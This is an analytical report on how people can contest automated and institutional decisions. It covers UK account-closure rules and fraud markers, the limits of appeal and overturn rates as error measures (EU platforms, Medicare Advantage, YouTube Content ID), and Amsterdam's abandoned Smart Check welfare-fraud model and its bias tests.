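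Britain has focused on account closures. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a bank must give 90 days' notice before it closes an account. In the notice, it must explain why in enough detail for the customer to understand, and say how to complain. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) estimates the cost to firms at £76.1 million over ten years.

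Many customers do not benefit from the change. It applies only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so someone who opened an account in 2015 is still entitled to only two months' notice. Larger businesses can agree to give up the protection. A bank also does not have to give any notice if it cannot complete its identity checks or has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used the account for serious crime. The Treasury first proposed a stricter test of reasonable belief, but relaxed it after firms objected that it would be too hard to meet.

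That exception may cover most closures. UK banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, ten times as many as in 2016–17, and mostly gave "financial crime reasons", according to freedom-of-information figures in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026). The new rules are more help to customers whose bank sees them as a credit or reputational risk, because none of the exceptions covers those reasons (DLA Piper, *Payment services and payment accounts*, 2025).

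The ombudsman can consider complaints about account closures whether or not the new rules apply. City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year* reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 such complaints in 2023/24 and upheld 36%, up from 27% or less in earlier years. Most of the complaints probably came from individuals, despite the headline, since the ombudsman resolved only 467 closure cases from small businesses that year. FIN.'s *Debanking complaints spike* reports that complaints about closures linked to financial crime or to politically exposed people had trebled.

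More recent uphold rates cover all financial products, so they don't show how often the Financial Ombudsman Service now upholds complaints about account closures. It upheld 30% of all complaints in 2025/26, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The rate fell to 26% between April and June 2026, or 30% excluding motor finance, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases*.

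| Remedy | What it covers | Time limit or usual speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US error investigation | Disputed electronic transfers | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 calendar days with a temporary credit | Freezes and closures |
| UK notice rules | Closure of accounts opened since 28 April 2026 | 90 days' notice | Suspected serious crime |
| UK ombudsman | Complaints about freezes, closures and fraud markers | Almost half of all cases within three months | Too slow for someone without access to wages |

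The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) says that 77% of cases ended within six months, excluding those about motor finance commission. A six-month wait may be tolerable for someone who has found another bank, but a person who can't reach her wages needs a decision within days. The ombudsman could put cases about accounts that are still frozen in a separate queue and first decide only how much money the bank should release.

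### Fraud markers

A customer whose bank suspects them of fraud may have trouble moving to another, because banks and lenders in Britain can record suspected fraud in a shared database run by Cifas, a fraud prevention service. Members added more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). These entries, or *markers*, can stay in the database for up to six years. A firm that finds one may turn down an application or close an account, but it isn't obliged to.

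People often learn about a fraud marker from its effects. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6096637*, Mr K discovered his after his bank told him it would close his account. He asked Cifas for his data and found that Volkswagen's finance company had reported a car finance application made in his name with altered bank statements. Mr K denies making the application.

A fraud marker can be wrong even when the firm had some reason for suspicion. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, Santander had declined Mr G's loan application and reported it to Cifas. When he complained, the bank asked him to bring identification to a branch before it would look into the marker. He went to the ombudsman instead, and Santander then accepted that the application was genuine. The ombudsman's investigator recommended that the bank remove the marker and pay him £200. Santander's request was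 reasonable if it doubted who had applied, but a bank should offer people who cannot or will not visit a branch another way to prove their identity.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276164*, the ombudsman sympathised with Mr O but found that TSB had recorded his fraud marker fairly. Cifas requires firms to apply a test based on evidence, and the ombudsman wrote that firms do not have to judge each customer individually under that test. A fixed test makes decisions more consistent, but it also means that someone who wants a marker removed should concentrate on the evidence for fraud, since describing the damage the marker has done is unlikely to be enough.

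If Novak's bank recorded her as a suspected money mule, she would need to show where the €1,240 came from and why she sent it on. The nurse might need to do something similar, because a lender that searched for the name and birth date could mistake her for Novak. As with credit reports, whoever removes the marker should also tell the firms that have already seen it.

### Automated flags and political exclusion

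Banks may close accounts when they suspect fraud, can't establish who a customer is, or discover that someone lied in an application. They may also close the accounts of customers who threaten staff or are expensive to check. If an account earns a bank €50 a year and one investigation costs €80, closing the account is cheaper than finding out whether the customer is honest. The bank also risks a heavy fine if it misses a money launderer, while losing an honest customer seldom costs it much.

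Regulators have good reason to want some accounts closed quickly. British firms have shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts, but organised criminals still move money, according to Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026).

In the US, the public argument about account closures has been mostly about politics. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order on "fair banking" directing regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason to criticise banks, and to look for banks that had refused or dropped customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. People call this *debanking*, a word they also use for any unwanted closure. The order did not create an appeal for customers.

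The OCC published a report on the nine largest national banks on 14 October 2026, and news organisations described its findings differently. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that banks had debanked customers over their views and business activities. IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026) mentions only policies that "may have restricted" services. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* reports that the banks' reputational risk policies led to numerous cases of customers being "disadvantaged" because of their ideology. A disadvantage could be much milder than a closure, so anyone citing the report should check what happened to each customer.

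The CFPB then targeted debanking practices at the same banks, one of its few moves under the current administration, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that the campaign could exceed the bureau's legal authority and conflict with its promise to avoid "novel legal theories".

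A claim of political exclusion needs different evidence from a dispute over an automated flag. Novak says the bank has its facts wrong and can prove it with her lease. A campaigner who says a bank closed his account because of his opinions may accept every fact in the file and object to the reason. He needs the bank's internal notes or proof that it treated similar customers differently. In 2023, the British politician Nigel Farage obtained such notes from the private bank Coutts by requesting his personal data. The notes covered his political views as well as commercial matters.

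Flags can also look political when they are not. If 2% of the 9,990 honest customers flagged in the earlier example belong to a political party, about 200 party members will have trouble with their bank even though the detector uses no data about politics. A neutral rule could also flag campaign groups unusually often, because a group that collects hundreds of small donations and quickly spends them has payments much like a money mule's. A regulator could check whether the payment pattern explains the closures by comparing campaign groups with sports clubs and charities whose payments follow the same pattern. If the bank closed a much larger share of the campaign groups' accounts, it would have to explain why.

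## What do appeal and overturn rates reveal about error?

Britain's financial ombudsman upheld 36% of complaints about closed accounts in 2023/24, but most customers who lost an account never complained, so the figure doesn't show what share of all closures were wrong. Judging an automated system by its appeals has the same problem. The usual measures are the appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which a reviewer reverses the first decision.

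In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal analysis of the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, calculates that YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, TikTok in 46.2%, Amazon in 67.1% and the online marketplace SHEIN in 93.5%.

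SHEIN's overturn rate is almost ten times YouTube's, but its decisions aren't necessarily wrong that much more often. SHEIN may be more willing to admit mistakes, or it may take a product down until the seller sends a missing safety certificate and then count the restored listing as a reversal.

Overall, Maynard puts the rate at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. This excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes. Including them, the rate would be 28% if Google rejected them all and 56% if it accepted them all. The platforms published newer reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

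### Can anyone compare the platforms?

Since July 2025 the platforms have had to use a common template for their reports. The European Commission says people can now easily compare how many moderation decisions each platform makes. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) are much less confident. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, they compared the eight largest social platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million individual records the same platforms had sent to a public EU database, and found data quality problems at all eight.

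The two sources should show the same number of times a platform enforced its terms on its own initiative, but for some platforms the numbers differ greatly.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

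Calculating an appeal rate requires a reliable count of decisions. The 15.4 million complaints TikTok decided equal 6% of the actions in its report but 9% of those in the database. Both percentages are rough, because some complaints come from people who wanted TikTok to remove someone else's post.

The platforms also report the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of flagged items that broke a rule. YouTube reported 86% for user content, the lowest of the eight, and TikTok reported almost 98%. So by their own figures, a larger share of YouTube's flags were wrong, yet YouTube reversed a far smaller share of complaints than TikTok did.

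TikTok's numbers are hard to reconcile. If 2.4% of its 258.7 million actions were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes, but by Maynard's figures it reversed about 7.1 million decisions. Some of those reversals may concern other kinds of decision, reviewers may have reversed correct decisions, or TikTok's way of measuring precision may miss some mistakes.

### Why the true rate could be 4% or 94%

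Suppose an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions in a year. People appeal 10% of them and win 40% of those appeals. If the reviewers are always right, 4,000 decisions were wrong and 6,000 were right, and nobody has checked the other 90,000. The error rate is 4% if all the unchecked decisions are right and 94% if all of them are wrong. With a for the appeal rate, o for the overturn rate and e for the true error rate,

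a·o ≤ e ≤ a·o + (1 − a)

The width of this range is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A different overturn rate would move the range up or down but leave it 90 percentage points wide. An error rate of 94% is implausible, but ruling it out takes evidence from outside the appeals.

The agency can get that evidence by investigating a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. If u is the share of unappealed decisions that are wrong, then

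e = a·o + (1 − a)·u

If an audit of 1,000 decisions finds 5% wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 8.5%. Chance could have moved the 5% by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the overall rate is probably between 7.3% and 9.7%. At 30 minutes a case and €40 an hour, the audit costs €20,000.

An audit is much less useful if the auditors cannot resolve every case they sample. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people never answer, and the auditors find 40 mistakes among the other 800. The share of wrong decisions in the sample could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, and the overall error rate anywhere from 7.6% to 25.6%. An agency that treated silence as proof that its decision was right, as HMRC in effect did with child benefit, would report an overall error rate of 7.6%.

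### Who appeals

Novak's office stops benefits in 400 cases a month and is wrong in 28 of them, or 7%. With the current letter, 20 people appeal and seven win. The table compares this with two other ways of inviting appeals, again assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| How the office invites appeals | Wrongly stopped claimants who appeal | Correctly stopped claimants who appeal | Overturn rate |
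|---|---|---|---|
| Present letter | 7 of 28 | 13 of 372 | 35% |
| Clear letter and paid advisers | 21 of 28 | 13 of 372 | 62% |
| The same, plus a one-tap appeal button | 21 of 28 | 100 of 372 | 17% |

The program is wrong 7% of the time in every row. People who can prove a mistake have more reason to appeal, which usually pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. Fear, short deadlines and unread letters stop other people with good cases from appealing. An easy form brings in many hopeless appeals, which lowers the overturn rate. A manager who saw only the last column might conclude that the clear letter had made the program worse and that the button had fixed it.

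Unfounded complaints could help explain YouTube's low rate. Maynard counts about 1.5 million cases in half a year in which YouTube suspended someone for manifestly unfounded complaints, 92% of the total for all the large platforms. That is consistent with YouTube receiving a very large number of unfounded complaints, but YouTube may also be too quick to call a complaint unfounded.

Few users take their complaints to an outside dispute body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided. Default decisions probably explain much of this high rate, and people who persist that long may have unusually strong cases, so the rate is weak evidence that the platforms' own reviewers are biased.

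### Which cases settle first

A decision-maker can also lower its overturn rate by conceding early. Suppose 100 people appeal and 50 of them are right. The office concedes the 40 most obvious cases before a reviewer rules. The reviewer decides the other 60 and reverses ten, so the office reports an overturn rate of 17%, although half the people who appealed were right. The EU platforms' reports have a separate category for appeals that ended without a decision, for example because the user withdrew. If a user withdraws because the platform has already restored the post, the overturn rate doesn't include that mistake.

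The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein built a theory of lawsuits on this kind of selection in 1984. In a simple version, both sides estimate the claimant's chance of winning. They go to trial only if the claimant is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement would suit them both:

claimant's estimate − defendant's estimate > combined legal costs ÷ amount at stake

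If Novak sues for €1,240 and each side would spend €200, they will go to court only if her estimate of her chances exceeds the office's by more than 32 percentage points (400 ÷ 1,240). Suppose she puts her chances at 95% and the office puts them at 85%. She would accept anything above €978 and the office would pay up to €1,254, so they settle. If she says 70% and the office says 30%, she wants at least €668 but the office will pay no more than €572, so they go to court.

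The two sides are most likely to disagree enough to go to judgment when the evidence is close to the legal standard. Clearly strong and clearly weak claims settle, and the close cases that remain split roughly evenly. Claimants would then win about half of all judgments whether the office was wrong in 5% or 50% of its original decisions.

The prediction of an even split assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake and are equally well informed. Agencies often have more at stake, because one ruling can affect thousands of other cases. Such an agency will settle the cases it fears losing and win most of the rest, so a good record in court may reflect which cases it chose to settle. The theory fits internal complaints poorly because users do not bargain with a platform and can complain for free, so there is no reason to expect rates near 50%.

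### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers are sometimes wrong too. Let w be the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, and f the share of right decisions that they reverse by mistake. Then

o = s·w + f·(1 − w), so w = (o − f) ÷ (s − f)

If reviewers reverse 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, an overturn rate of 40% means (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 43%, of the appealed decisions were wrong. Of the agency's 10,000 appeals, about 4,290 should have succeeded. Reviewers granted 3,430 of those and missed 860, and they granted another 570 that should have failed. The overturn rate is close to the share of appealed decisions that were wrong only because the missed appeals and the wrongly granted ones nearly cancel out.

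When reviewers are less careful, overturn rates can differ widely even if the share of appealed decisions that were wrong is about the same. Suppose YouTube's reviewers reversed 20% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones, while TikTok's reversed 95% and 10%. With these invented accuracy figures, YouTube's overturn rate of 9.6% and TikTok's 46.2% would both mean that about 42% or 43% of appealed decisions were wrong, and almost all of the difference between the companies' overturn rates would come from their reviewers.

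Auditors of unappealed decisions need to be more accurate than this. If 5% of those decisions are wrong, auditors who reverse 80% of wrong decisions (s) and 10% of right ones (f) will report an error rate of 13.5%, because most of the decisions they reverse are right. An agency can measure s and f by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. For an audit, it should also have a second auditor re-examine every mistake the first one reports.

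### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that replace the US government's own health cover for many older and disabled people. The insurer usually has to approve costly care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy, in advance. In 2024 insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%). People appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. These figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't separate software's decisions from those of staff, so they can't be used to measure any algorithm's accuracy.

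The 80.7% covers only appealed refusals, though critics often quote it as though it applied to all of them. If every reversal was correct, at least 9.3% of all refusals were wrong (0.115 × 0.807), and the true share could be as high as 97.8% if every unappealed refusal was wrong too. The reviewers in the earlier example could not have produced these results, since the formula would make 101% of the appealed refusals wrong. Compared with them, insurers' reviewers must reverse either more of the wrong refusals or more of the right ones.

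KFF notes that some appeals may have succeeded only because they included a document missing from the original request. In those cases, the insurer's refusal was reasonable on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the care and had to wait for it. A better decision model would not prevent these refusals, but a better request form might prevent many of them.

The appeal rate alone is not enough to estimate how strong the unfiled appeals would have been. In the government's own Medicare programme in 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for non-emergency ambulance journeys they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. This is what one would expect if people appeal only the strongest cases when appeals are rare. But among the private insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate,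 51%.

A random audit can estimate how many refusals are wrong, including those nobody appeals. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers, drawn at random from one week in June 2019, and estimated that 13% of refusals had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of refusals and won a little over 80% of those appeals, so appeals overturned about 6% of all refusals. The audit's estimate is about twice that share, but far below the 80% overturn rate. The sample was small, and meeting the coverage rules is not quite the same test as winning an appeal, but the audit is much better evidence about ordinary refusals than the overturn rate.

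### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that rights holders have registered. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the rights holder, who can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising income. In 2024 it made more than 2.2 billion claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims, about 12 million, and won more than 65% of those disputes. Confirmed errors therefore made up only about 0.35% of the automated claims, but more than 99% were never disputed.

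People have drawn opposite conclusions from such figures since YouTube first published them. In the first half of 2021 there were 772 million copyright claims, and uploaders won 60% of their disputes, according to the digital rights group EFF. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* emphasised how few claims uploaders disputed. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, treated the same data as proof that filters block too much. Both read too much into the data, because the 60% covers only disputed claims. Uploaders may accept a wrong claim because the video earns nothing, or because they fear a penalty against their channel if they persist and lose.

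The rights holder who made the claim decides whether to release it. If they do not reply within 30 days, the claim expires and YouTube counts the dispute as a win for the uploader. As with default decisions, an expired claim may have been valid, and a claim that the rights holder upholds may have been wrong because nobody independent has reviewed it.

TorrentFreak also reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims, about twice the rate for automated ones, and suggests that human involvement provokes more complaints. But people may file manual claims mainly for the difficult cases that Content ID misses, so the difference does not show that people make more mistakes than the software.

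In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID directly by privately uploading several thousand videos containing music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone, which they attributed to "copyright trolls", and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They found the matching technology advanced and mostly blamed YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID.

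Content ID claimed 45% of the test videos that deserved no claim, which does not mean that 45% of its claims are wrong. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 videos contain protected music and 50 do not. At the rates in the test, Content ID would make about 522 correct claims and 22 wrong ones, so 4% of its claims would be wrong. If the videos were split evenly, 45% of its claims would be wrong. The researchers chose the music, so their rates may not hold for ordinary uploads. Finding out what share of real claims are wrong would require YouTube to let outsiders check who owns the music in a random sample of claims.

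### What should a decision-maker publish?

An agency or platform should publish enough information for an outsider to repeat the calculations above. Each statistic needs its own safeguard, because managers can improve most of them without correcting any decisions.

| Statistic | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions, by type and by whether staff took part | Merge several decisions into one, or split one into several | Fix the counting rules in advance and recalculate earlier years after any change |
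| All appeals received, including invalid and withdrawn ones | Label awkward appeals invalid | An outsider checks a sample of the labels |
| Outcomes: conceded early, upheld, partly reversed, fully reversed, or expired | Concede strong cases quietly, or count a tiny correction as a reversal | Report each outcome separately, with the amount restored |
| Time until the person gets the money, post or account back | Stop the clock while waiting for documents | Count from the first contact and report the slowest tenth |
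| Error rate in a random sample of unappealed decisions | Leave out hard cases, or treat silence as agreement | An outside body draws the sample and reports unresolved cases |
| Reviewers' accuracy on test cases | Use easy cases, or let reviewers recognise them | Hide realistic cases among ordinary appeals |

Small changes in how platforms count cases can greatly affect the figures they report. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals from people whose reports about Tumblr posts had failed. It classes 159 as invalid and two as rejected, so an overturn rate for valid appeals would be based on only two cases. Since April 2025, YouTube has counted a terminated channel only once per reporting period, however many rules it broke, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Google also revised its figures for restored videos in one quarter of 2023 because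 of software bugs. A reader who missed these notes could mistake a new counting rule for a change in moderation, though none of this suggests bad faith.

The figures should also be broken down by kind of decision and language group, with very small groups combined to protect privacy. Medicare Advantage data currently combine figures for hospital stays with those for wheelchairs. The US agency that runs Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each plan and service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

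No manager should have a target for the overturn rate. If the reviewers in the earlier example came under pressure and reversed only 40% of wrong decisions instead of 80%, the overturn rate would fall from 40% to 23%. The agency could present this as an improvement, even though three times as many people would lose appeals they should have won. A target for the audited error rate is safer, provided that the auditors do not work for the manager who has to meet it.

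## Can people contest a public algorithm before it is used?

People can appeal only when there is a decision to appeal against. Suppose Novak's city plans to give every new benefit applicant a risk score and to investigate the people with the highest scores. An applicant who has to hand over her bank statements, and then receives the benefit in full, has no refusal to appeal. She may still object to the city going through people's finances because of a score, but an officer who reviews her file can't settle that objection. She also can't learn from her own file whether the program selects women more often than men.

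Disputes over whether a city should profile welfare recipients concern everyone it scores, and better facts may not end them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the auditing group Algorithm Audit thinks governments should be allowed to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International thinks they should not use AI for such decisions at all. The subtitle of its report *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality".

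### From being told to having a veto

Novak's city could involve claimants in its plan to different degrees. It informs them if it publishes the plan and answers questions. It consults them if it asks for advice that it must consider but may reject. In co-design, claimants work with the developers on which data to use and how to test the program, although usually after someone else has decided to build it. Claimants with a veto can stop the program. In 1969, the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked such arrangements on a ladder, and she considered it tokenism to inform and consult people without giving them power.

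The differences matter most when claimants say no, because without a veto the city can go ahead anyway. But a veto for claimants would weaken other residents' say in how the city checks applications. Those residents pay for the benefits, and they can vote out a city council but not a claimants' panel.

In Alfrink and colleagues' framework, *agonistic* design treats lasting disagreement as legitimate, so the city and the claimants would not have to settle their dispute. The city would publish the claimants' objections next to its own reasons, agree with them beforehand on which test results would end the project, and reopen the argument after a trial. Ordinary co-design can hide this kind of conflict. If claimants object to scoring people at all, developers who respond by deleting a variable may improve the program, but they have not answered the objection.

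### How Smart Check was supposed to work

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to take over the screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. The caseworkers screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. With Smart Check, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

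The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score, and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

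Three employees then handled each flagged case, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the program. One checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also carried out privacy and human rights impact assessments and trained staff not to trust the score too readily. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

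These safeguards did not address a weakness in the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis of the model. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more than another, the model could learn the same bias.

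### The clients' council says stop

Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of their organisations. Gemeente Amsterdam's ordinance *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) let the council advise the city executive on welfare policy, whether or not it was asked to. The council's role was consultative, as the executive had to weigh its advice expressly but did not have to follow it. The council could not take up individual cases.

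City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the program. It thought that using year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and it objected to algorithms that processed citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the program was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

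The last argument is weaker than the others, because caseworkers screened every application anyway and the program was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. The objection about democratic control was harder to answer. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month set for its launch, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval.

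### Two bias tests with opposite results

In the spring of 2022 the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports compared the model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
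|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth. If the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, making one measure equal will usually make another less equal. City officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it is a value judgment that a clients' council could have debated.

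The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight past cases had in training, depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. But the gap on the fourth measure widened, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still unfair to migrant women.

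The pilot ran from spring to summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

A pilot this small can't establish much about bias. Suppose 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men, and the model wrongly flagged 80 people. A gap of 22% would mean 44 women and 36 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted roughly another year of testing, which would have given a clearer answer but exposed more applicants to a program that might discriminate against them.

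Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The city's final evaluation concluded that it appeared to perform better, with fewer false positives. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city had no direct comparison to support either view. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. A model trained mostly on suspicious cases needs a higher cut-off for ordinary ones, which may explain the excessive flagging.

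### What the objection changed

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that it would prevent discrimination. Members of the city council agreed with him the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's account of the project, credits the Participation Council with valuable input on the program's design. The developers removed age and some other variables in response to the council's objection, but the city still began the pilot a year after the council had asked it to stop.

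It is less clear whether the objection helped to end the project 20 months later. Openresearch.amsterdam notes that the politicians' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, but the politicians may have reached them independently. The alderman also had inconclusive bias results and a recommendation to end the project, which de Zwart had presented earlier that month. The council's warning may have made officials test more carefully, but nobody has shown that they would have continued the project without it.

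The Participation Council did not last much longer than Smart Check. The city council abolished it in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. For the next year, the city consulted clients' organisations, but no ordinance gave them a formal role.

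A successor council, also without a veto, followed under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The council has six weeks to answer a request for advice and can extend this once by four weeks. The city may ignore advice that arrives late. City staff help the council with research and write up its advice, which saves the volunteers work but makes them depend on the people they are advising.

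Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### Oakland, San Francisco and the West Midlands

Some places have permanent rules for such disputes. In Oakland, California, a 2018 ordinance requires a city department that wants new surveillance technology to publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a draft policy for using it. A commission of residents reviews both in public and advises the elected city council, which votes after a public hearing. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. In 2021 the council banned predictive policing software altogether.

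In May 2019, after a campaign by 26 local organisations, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban the city government from using facial recognition and to require public approval for any new surveillance tool. Voters weakened the approval rule in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets the police adopt a tool first and seek approval within a year, as Pi and colleagues report in their study of disputes over AI. Refusing approval is harder by then because officers are used to the tool and the city has paid for it. A lawsuit filed in 2024 alleged that police had evaded the facial recognition ban by getting other people to run searches for them.

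The police force in the West Midlands of England and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up an ethics committee in 2019 to review projects that use police data. The committee publishes its papers and advice, but the chief constable does not have to follow the advice. In 2020 the papers showed that a coding error had made a model for predicting serious violence look far more accurate than it was. The developers, not the committee, had found the error. But without a duty to publish, the public might never have learned how close the faulty model had come to being used.

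A count of approvals and rejections would be a poor measure of either body's influence. Suppose a committee reviews 40 proposals, approves 25 unchanged, asks for changes to 12 and rejects three. Its rejection rate is only 7.5%, but departments may have dropped ten other proposals because they expected the committee to reject them. The changes to the 12 could range from a new paragraph in a policy to a ban on using children's data. A useful record would follow each proposal from the first draft to the system the department finally used, and would include the department's reasons for rejecting any advice.

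### Who contests AI, and what happens

Pi and colleagues coded 43 real disputes by who took part and how they ended. Public-interest groups took part in 31, affected individuals in 26, unions, employees or professional bodies in 14, and regulators in 12. Affected individuals acted without any of the others in only two cases. An Air Canada passenger misled by a chatbot won compensation, and a McDonald's customer who sued over voice recordings got nothing.

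The organisations they challenged responded in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people whose home-care hours had risen, while nearly half had lost many of theirs |
| Restrict ways to challenge | São Paulo argued that data protection law did not cover facial recognition in its metro |
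| Justify the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading system "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho called its formula for setting care budgets a trade secret |
| Concede little, or slowly | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula and had not finished by 2026 |

The organisation abandoned the system in 16 of the 43 cases, and 15 cases led to wider reforms of policy or practice. Only seven brought affected people compensation or restored what they had lost. Six produced a symbolic result or none, and 16 were still going on in some form. Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. The researchers looked for prominent cases, so 16 in 43 is not an estimate of the chance that a typical challenge will end a system.

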